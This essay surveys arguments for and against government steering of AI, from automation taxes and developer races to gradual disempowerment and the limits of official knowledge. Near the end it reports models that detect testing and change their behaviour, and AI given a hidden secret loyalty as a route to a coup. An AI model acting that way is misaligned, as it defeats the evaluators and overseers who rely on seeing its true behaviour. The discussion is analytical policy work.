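The case for new tasks depends on people still having something to add. In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson wrote that AI was "not ready to automate most expert work" and that machines with general human abilities were a distant goal. By November, Rodrik was taking seriously economist Jason Furman's claim that AI would outperform trained economists in White House staff jobs.

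*Steering Technological Progress*, a theoretical study, suggests that if Furman is right, steering technology at first becomes more worthwhile as technology reduces the value of labour. Beyond a threshold, steering becomes less effective, and governments should shift towards redistributing income. Steering is also more useful in countries with weak safety nets.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile at a different turning point, when office workers and other cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) is more optimistic about redistribution. In its model, wages fall for workers who compete with AI, but total output grows enough for government policy to leave all workers better off. A government that steers AI should therefore also prepare to redistribute income, since nobody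 knows when the first turning point will arrive.

### Foreign competition

A country that makes automation more expensive may lose business to one that does not. Sports authorities can test every competitor for drugs, to use Rodrik's comparison, but no authority covers all the world's employers. Ojanen and colleagues note that the European Commission has already proposed loosening its digital rules in response to geopolitical competition.

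How much foreign competition matters depends on the policy. An automation tax would raise costs for an exporter but not for its foreign rivals. A payroll tax cut would lower employers' costs, though the government would have to find the money elsewhere. Hospitals and schools face little foreign competition, so they are a sensible place to start.

If pro-worker tools also raise output, a country may gain an advantage by adopting them. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform introduced a chatbot that makes phone calls for couriers with hearing impairments. These couriers had received lower customer ratings than others, but with the tool they caught up and then outperformed them. The example is encouraging, but the company chose to build the tool for itself, so it does not show that a country could afford to prevent more profitable forms of automation.

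### Who sets the goal and who can reverse it

In its AI+ plan, the Chinese government also promises to guide innovation towards work that creates jobs, so the two positions differ more in who controls the policy than in their stated aims. The Chinese leadership sets the targets, and citizens cannot vote it out. Under the democratic version, a legislature sets the goal, companies and workers can challenge it in public and in court, and a later majority can repeal it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also say they do not want the federal government to dictate exactly how people use AI.

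The power to reverse a policy has a drawback, since a company that needs ten years to develop a tool cannot rely on a subsidy that the next government may cancel. Elections also don't guarantee that citizens choose the goal. The European experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues wanted more citizen participation in AI governance but thought it less likely to happen. In the United States, about half of the fall in taxes on software and equipment came from rules that let companies write off more of their investment. Elected politicians approved those rules, but few voters can have known that the changes might also speed up automation.

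## The case that existential risk requires state power

A legislature can repeal a badly designed tax on automation, but it cannot reverse human extinction or a loss of control over AI systems. People who worry about existential risk therefore conclude that governments must act before such a harm occurs, using powers that companies and private groups lack.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets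 of glass had been enough, any determined student could have destroyed a city.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no mechanism reliably solves global problems when countries' vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have widely varied motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade.

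Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation happens | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that someone will attempt it | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain from an action that could devastate the world | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance |
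| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly harmful action | Much more severe global warming | Rules that every state adopts and enforces |
| 0 | Everyone proceeds in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if every actor shares it |

Bostrom arrives at strong policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. Ending all research would mean permanent stagnation. Slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective research gives more time to prepare, but doesn't help if no protection is possible. Secrecy fails because other scientists rediscover the idea. Changing people's motives does little against Type 1 vulnerabilities, because a single attacker may be enough. Bostrom guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5% or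 10%.

The most extreme policing Nick Bostrom describes is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings for suspicious activity. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A government might have only days of warning before an attack, which is too little time to build the system, so it might have to be built in advance and kept on standby.

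This conclusion depends on the hypothesis being true, which Bostrom considers an open question. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, either of which could entrench a tyranny. He also describes much narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. If AI makes biological attacks easier, governments could try these long before requiring everyone to wear a camera.

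Critics object that Bostrom's urn makes invention look like pure chance, when researchers can often tell where a line of work is heading. He partly agrees, and suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. Better clues would let a government achieve more by controlling particular technologies, so it would have less need to watch everyone.

### A race between developers

Suppose an AI company can release a model before finishing its safety work. Releasing it early earns the company 10 but adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world 10,000, which is an expected cost of 100. The company bears only 1% of that expected cost, or 1, so it expects to gain 9 and releases the model, even though the expected net loss to the world as a whole, including the company, is 90.

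Now suppose five companies face the same choice, and each would gain its 10 by taking business from the others. If all five press ahead, their gains cancel out, the chance of disaster rises by five points, and the expected cost is 500, of which each company bears 5. They would all have done better to wait, but a company that stopped alone would lose 10 in business and save only 1 in expected cost.

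Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help, but only up to a point. A company worth 500 cannot pay damages of 10,000, so the most it expects to lose in court is 1% of 500, or 5, still less than 10. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants regulation in addition to existing liability. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

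If a government orders all five companies to wait, none of them loses business to the others, and the government doesn't have to collect damages after a disaster.

### How much companies can hold back on their own

The example leaves out the rewards of a good reputation. According to Amodei, many people join Anthropic because of its safety practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the same practices. The company in the example would wait without being ordered to if caution brought it staff and customers worth more than 9. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He also thinks that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic pushes its rivals towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

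Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. No safety incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

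The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests similar waits in the AI Futures Project's model. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

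| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
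| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other independently. The organisation also favours a much longer slowdown. The figure of 2 to 3 days measures only lost speed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the delay will be worth far more than that.

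Even so, these measures fall well short of Amodei's own hopes. In his September essay, he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. No company could wait that long alone when its rivals are months behind. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases.

Many employees of Amodei's competitors also want help from governments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes an open letter from staff at frontier laboratories, which asks governments to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Amodei and at least one OpenAI employee signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter suggests that people inside the AI race think their employers can't leave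 it on their own, though Amodei's critics have pointed out that established companies can gain from rules that keep out newcomers.

### A race between states

A large country would bear much more of the harm from a global disaster than a company would. Suppose pressing ahead with AI carries an expected global harm of 100, and the country would bear 20% of it. Its government would not press ahead for a gain of 10, because the country's own expected loss is 20. But a government that believes AI will decide the next war may value a lead at 50 and press ahead anyway. No authority can order all governments to stop, as a government can with the companies under it.

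Bostrom illustrates this with a variation on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Before the first test, scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had found a 1% chance that it could, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they would have feared that Hitler would not wait, and might have gone ahead with the test.

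Amodei rejects a halt to AI development, partly because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and he says US companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead is much shorter, the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Other researchers have drafted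 a full international agreement to slow or stop the most advanced AI work, possibly for decades. Governments would introduce it in stages and monitor existing AI chips.

Chips make such an agreement more practical than Bostrom's ban on glass, because frontier training needs very large numbers of them and few companies can make them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also points out that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before when political will was strong, but it is fairly pessimistic, especially about restraint between countries. The history of nuclear weapons gives reasons for both hope and pessimism. Treaties helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, but decades of negotiation did not persuade the superpowers to give up their arsenals.

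China and the United States began a dialogue on AI in May 2026, but diplomacy is still far from an agreement of this kind. A dialogue lets each side explain its fears without obliging either to slow down.

Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

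In Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping endorsed the principle behind the compact, that humans must keep control of AI, so the principle is not the main obstacle. As announced, the compact sets no limit on training and creates no body that could enforce one. Its most useful part for the race is independent checking. A government that could see what foreign laboratories were doing would have less reason to assume the worst, and any later limit would depend on inspections that both sides trusted.

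### If nobody knows the probabilities

The one percentage point in the race example is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure. Bostrom doesn't claim to know how likely his hypothesis is, and some AI risks may involve the deep uncertainty Fry describes, in which a regulator cannot estimate the odds at all.

But a regulator may not need the exact figure. In the example, pressing ahead harms the world whenever it raises the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1% of the 10,000 loss equals the gain of 10. The company, which bears 1% of the loss, stops only if the increase exceeds 10 points. It will therefore make the wrong choice if the true increase is between 0.1 and 10 points.

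This reply is limited because faster progress also benefits people outside the company. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If pressing ahead brought 60 in benefits to patients and others, the world would gain unless the risk rose by more than 0.7 points.

The size of the disaster is also a guess. If the loss were 10 million instead of 10,000, an added risk of one in a million would be enough to make pressing ahead for a gain of 10 wrong, and hardly any new technology could pass that test. The same reasoning could also rule out the state's own emergency powers, because they carry a small chance of permanent tyranny.

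The case for state power needs some evidence that the danger is well above zero. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has supplied a little. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. That is a good reason to test more and move carefully, but it isn't enough to determine how many years of medical progress a government should give up.

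### Gradual disempowerment

Bostrom's black balls and the race between developers mostly concern sudden disasters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system seized power or disobeyed its owner. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. AI could remove that need.

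Wages account for about 60% of US output, and consumer spending for about 70%. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because their customers have money, and most customers earn it by working. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose out to those that don't. Employers and students then stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement easier. People might remain rich for a while through investments or state payments, but businesses would respond less and less to what people wanted. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy.

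Ideas have always spread through people, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI that writes, recommends and converses could spread ideas whether or not those ideas benefited people. AI companions are part of this change. They can offer more patience and affection than many people get from others, so each user may have a good reason to use one. But the more conversation, news and advice people got from AI, the less influence they would have over their common culture. People learned to distrust spam slowly, and new forms of manipulation could arrive faster than they learned to resist them.

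States depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police could ignore almost everyone. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws and advised the politicians.

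Losses in one area would speed up losses in the others. Companies that grew rich from automation could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and win laws and public attitudes that favoured more automation. Eventually people could neither command resources nor change the outcome, and some might be unable to secure food.

The argument connects everyday harms to existential ones. A worker who loses a job to AI also loses the power to strike, and deskilling makes it harder to take the work back later. Each loss might be reversible alone, but people would have fewer ways to reverse them as they accumulated. This closely resembles Bostrom's Type 2b vulnerability, in which many actors each do something slightly harmful for ordinary reasons, so no single company or user could prevent the combined harm by behaving well.

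Kulveit and colleagues offer a chain of plausible mechanisms rather than a forecast. They report that labour's share of US output had stayed remarkably stable for over a century, so that measure showed no sign of the first step in the chain when they wrote. They propose tracking AI's share of output and how many major corporate decisions it makes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a further weakness in such scenarios, which assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might instead cause unrest or a collapse in spending that leaves AI companies short of money. That could give people a chance to change course, though a crisis might also help whoever already controls the most AI.

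### When the state becomes the threat

To slow disempowerment, governments could require human decisions in critical areas, limit the assets AI systems can own, and tax AI revenue to support people's incomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and a country that limits AI while others don't may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

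They also warn that the remedies could give the state too much power over its citizens. If AI replaced most wages and the government paid everyone an income from taxes on AI companies, people would not starve, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Redistribution, which economists recommend if AI replaces most expert work, would therefore give the state new power over citizens who were losing their influence over it. A state that decided what AI companions could say, to protect culture, would have similar power over what people believed.

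One reply is that a weak state would leave the same power with AI companies, whose customers cannot vote them out. Another is to give people shares in AI companies instead of monthly payments. But ownership may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

The arguments support some state powers much more than others. To stop a race between developers, a government needs authority over a handful of companies and their chips, but it doesn't need to watch its citizens, pay their incomes or approve their conversations. Even a power to halt training could be abused, for example to punish a company that had criticised the president, so Amodei wants its use to follow a well-defined administrative process. Slowing gradual disempowerment would take much broader powers over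 work and culture, which are the ones most likely to make citizens dependent on the state.

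## The case that governments know too little to steer AI

Officials can use the powers described so far well only if they can tell a harmful use of AI from a good one, or a dangerous model from a safe one. An older line of argument holds that they usually can't, however honest and hard-working they are, because the facts they need are scattered among millions of people, disappear when summarised, or don't exist yet. *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, describes persistent disagreement even about the technology's trajectory, capabilities and implications.

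### Dispersed knowledge

Hayek wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) in answer to economists who thought a well-informed planning board could run an economy. He accepted that somebody has to plan. The dispute was over whether one authority or many separate people should do it.

Hayek conceded that experts may well hold the best scientific knowledge, but argued that most economic decisions also need "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamer will sail half empty. Turning such knowledge into statistics for a central board means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Prices avoid this problem. If a source of tin dries up, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

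When China's CAC set its two-hour reminder for AI companions, it had to choose one interval for every user. Two hours may be far too long for a teenager who has stopped seeing friends, and a reminder may be pointless for a housebound widow whose alternative is television. The user may know which case is closer to their own, and a sister or flatmate may know better. The CAC can find out how long people talk, but the teenager and the widow may talk for equally long.

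Hayek's argument is much weaker against testing frontier models. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a scientific question, and the answer doesn't depend on local circumstances. Prices don't help much here, because nobody pays for the risk they impose on strangers. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself accepted bans on some poisonous substances and limits on working hours.

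### What officials can count

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), explained how governments do damage even when they collect a great deal of information. Officials can only manage what they can record, so they make simplified records of society and then change society to match them. In Scott's best-known example, German foresters began in the late 18th century to replace mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second grew badly because the foresters, whose tables recorded timber but not undergrowth, had cleared away the undergrowth and deadwood that kept the soil healthy.

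Scott thought that simplification led to disaster only when combined with extreme confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to force its plan through, and a society too weak to resist. Soviet collectivisation had all four. A democracy can make the foresters' mistake, but its courts, newspapers and voters have a better chance of stopping it.

A provincial official who has to meet the AI+ plan's target of 70% penetration by 2027 can count the AI agents that hospitals have installed. It is much harder to find out whether nurses trust the agents, work around them or have stopped checking for errors themselves. If promotion depends on the count, the official will install more agents, and officials in Beijing will see a success. This is a prediction from Scott's account, and no one has yet shown that it is true of the plan.

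### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government could change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, changing the technology is hard because people have built their lives and businesses around it, as they have around cars in car-dependent suburbs.

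Suppose a health ministry has to decide whether care homes may give residents AI companions. In the first year, nobody can know how five years of use will affect residents' memories or how often their families visit. The ministry might know after ten years, but by then the homes might employ half as many carers, and residents might grieve if the ministry took their companions away.

The Collingridge dilemma, which people often cite as a reason to leave technology alone, is just as much a reason not to wait. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse. For example, a ministry could allow AI companions in some care homes and forbid those homes to cut staff during the trial.

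### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer goes further in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that people should be free to try new technologies and business models by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show serious harm. His main example is the internet, which the Clinton administration chose in 1997 to leave largely to private companies.

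On this view, society corrects harms through experience. Customers leave bad products, competitors offer safer ones, and courts develop rules from the cases of people who were injured. A regulator who decides before a product is released has no such cases to learn from. The regulator also has an incentive to block too much, because approving a harmful product brings blame, while the people who would have gained from a blocked product rarely find out. Aaron Wildavsky argued similarly in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that a society which allows only what it already knows to be safe will stop learning what is safe.

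A simple example shows when this works. Suppose a product has an 80% chance of being useful, with a benefit to society of 10 a month, and a 20% chance of being harmful, with a loss of 20 a month until someone forces a correction. Prior approval takes a year and is always right. Immediate release gains an expected 96 over that year but loses an expected 4 for each month the harm goes uncorrected.

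| Time taken to correct the harm | Expected cost of the harm | Immediate release compared with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 | Better by 72 |
| 24 months | 96 | Equal |
| 10 years | 480 | Worse by 384 |

The case for permissionless innovation is therefore strong for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because its users will discover the errors fairly soon, but weaker for isolation that builds up over years and is hard to prove in court. Competition could even make isolation worse if users prefer the AI companions that are hardest to stop using.

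Regulators make mistakes, which strengthens Thierer's case, but some cope well with AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025, 76% of them in radiology. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong because it reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. However, this is one analyst's rating, and most of the authorised devices are narrow systems that reviewers can test. None are generative AI devices.

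### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan, who wants to steer AI research away from automation, and Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton, are also wary of drastic intervention, for different reasons. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society slowly because building products and reorganising work takes much longer than inventing a method. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

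They don't share Thierer's confidence in markets, and expect AI to bring familiar problems of capitalism such as inequality. They also don't treat official ignorance as permanent, and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal of its own. They object to drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

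Slow adoption doesn't protect against terrorists, who don't have to reorganise a company before using AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) address this problem in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. A halt order under the FRONTIER Act would have the first two, though Congress would have authorised it and a court could review it.

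They also doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities scarce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Supporters of an international agreement would rely on the scarcity of chips. But a breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo chip controls, and a government trying to preserve them might have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, then the publication of research.

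In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption in a similar way. It restricted exports, proposed back doors for law enforcement and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent is a good reason to doubt officials' foresight, but it doesn't show that every restriction is mistaken. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing before release could give defenders useful time.

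### What resilience policy consists of

Kapoor and Narayanan's main alternative is resilience, through defences that work whether or not the attacker used AI. In cybersecurity, this means paying people who find and report flaws, testing software automatically and installing fixes quickly. They want governments to extend these protections to schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which often can't defend themselves. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI so that others can close the gaps they find.

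Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from automated tools that search software for flaws. For years these tools have been free for anyone to download and have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Defenders fared worse when computer worms were new and teenagers could shut down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that AI could shift the balance toward attackers again.

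Governments would also need to know where their countries are vulnerable to AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, alongside tests of the models. A model that poses a modest risk in a country with well-defended hospitals could pose a serious one where hospitals are poorly defended.

Resilience requires less of AI companies than prior approval does, but a great deal of the state. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to work together, and someone has to get warnings to thousands of hospitals and schools. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is poor at this, and think that is partly why orders to a few AI companies look attractive. Resilience also involves some commands, since a government that requires DNA screening is regulating the companies that make DNA.

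By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had put more weight on changing institutions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) calls AI transformative, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. The paper sorts responses to AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take seriously the human and organisational limits on its effects. Many AI executives, and some of their fiercest critics, accept the potential but ignore the limits. Others accept the limits and try to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the limits seriously, and say too few people do.

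Their example is medicine, where AI may soon find drugs faster but clinical trials take years. A government could ask which parts of testing it can safely speed up, rather than treat the trials as fixed or assume that superintelligence will eliminate them. This is a demanding form of steering, but the state would be changing its own procedures, which it should understand better than an AI laboratory's next model.

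### Could AI supply the missing knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could overturn Hayek's conclusion. It can capture as data the know-how that people could never write down, and it lets one decision-maker process far more of that data. Even in the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

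They model a head office and *N* local managers. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, α the share of that value the manager could produce alone, and *K* the number of managers' operations the head office can process. Once local knowledge can travel, central control is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 shops and α at 0.2, a head office that can process only ten shops needs λ to be above about 12. If AI lets it process all 100, λ only needs to be above about 1.2.

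Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that local people may keep an advantage when cases are rare, preferences are unusual or times are turbulent. Their evidence also comes from companies, which have a fairly clear goal and lose business when head office gets things wrong. A government has many goals, and its citizens can't easily switch to a different government.

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi describe a language model as a "coarse-graining", a compressed summary that keeps the main patterns in its data and discards the rest. Prices and census categories are summaries too, and what they leave out can hurt people. In 19th-century Chicago, for example, merchants sorted grain into broad grades. The owners of grain elevators mixed good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers who felt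 cheated struggled to explain how. Citizens may find it even harder to explain what an AI system has missed about them.

More data would not settle what a government should want. It may want elderly people to have company and carers to have jobs, and no dataset can establish how much of one it should give up for the other. Censorship is another problem. Chinese developers train models to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and officials who rely on such models could miss problems that the Party would rather not discuss. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provinces in Maoist China exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved.

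AI does not have to serve central government. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), Farrell contrasts using AI to make officials obey their leaders with reforms that give officials more freedom to respond to the public, which is closer to what Hayek wanted. In *AI as a social technology by Henry Farell*, a listener at one of Farrell's talks objects that he is too dismissive of the chance that human-level AI will arrive soon. Such a system might read every original record instead of a summary, which would weaken the argument that summaries lose detail. But it would still have to rely on false harvest reports if those were the records, and someone would still have to choose between the carers and the residents.

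### When the first error is irreversible

Trial and error works only if someone survives the errors to learn from them. If a harm can never be corrected, the expected damage in the approval example keeps growing, and a year's head start can't make up for it. How much of AI policy this applies to depends on which harms can be corrected.

| Harm | Could society still correct its mistake? |
|---|---|
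| Dependence on an AI companion | Yes. A suicide is irreversible, but the government can still change the rule for other users |
| Job loss and deskilling | Mostly, though some careers and trades may not recover |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Usually, at the cost of the lives already lost |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes at first, then less and less |
| Loss of control | Perhaps not |
| Human extinction | No |

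The reply is therefore decisive for extinction, strong for loss of control and the late stages of disempowerment, and weak for most everyday harms. After an attack that killed millions, survivors could still change the law, but few people would accept those deaths as a way to learn.

Thierer allows for precaution when a harm is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so the remaining dispute is largely about probability. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and that it will become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's assurances about its limits irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously but see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, which they plan to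 repeat as models improve, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

Even a regulator that accepts that AI can be dangerous may not be able to tell which models are. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this problem. The regulator might then approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one without knowing it.

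Governments can act despite that uncertainty. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find it unclear how far automated AI research will speed up progress or create severe risks, but still think some preparation is justified. Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions supports a similar approach to open-weight models. A government can delay a release and allow it later, but nobody can recall the copies once they are public. Delay still disadvantages people who would have used the model, including defenders looking for flaws in their own software, and it achieves little unless someone uses the time to run tests or repair those flaws.

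## The case that state control is itself a catastrophic risk

A government strong enough to manage AI's effects could use AI to make its own rule permanent, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. This is a more serious objection to state steering than the objection that governments know too little, because voters can replace a government that knows too little.

### Why rulers have needed other people

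Every ruler depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

If a coup needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, all ten will obey only about 11% of the time. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much protection the possibility of refusal can give.

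Workers have had similar power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites research suggesting that factory employment made democracy more likely by making mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Gradual disempowerment would remove this leverage without anyone planning it, but a ruler could also remove it on purpose.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could seize power. A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who builds or modifies AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it hides until it controls something important. Or a few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

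Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so this is a forecast. State steering could make a coup more or less likely. Government inspectors might find a secret loyalty that a company had missed or planted in its AI, but a government that took over the leading laboratories would give a few officials exclusive access to the best AI.

### Lasting totalitarianism

A group that seizes power still has to keep it. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in a 2005 post on the blog site Econlib that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese people return to relatively normal lives.

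Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if its new leaders are as committed to it as the old ones. But to keep up with freer rivals, it has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world, and what they learn may weaken their commitment. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the problem of succession. He also fears moves towards world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from or fall behind.

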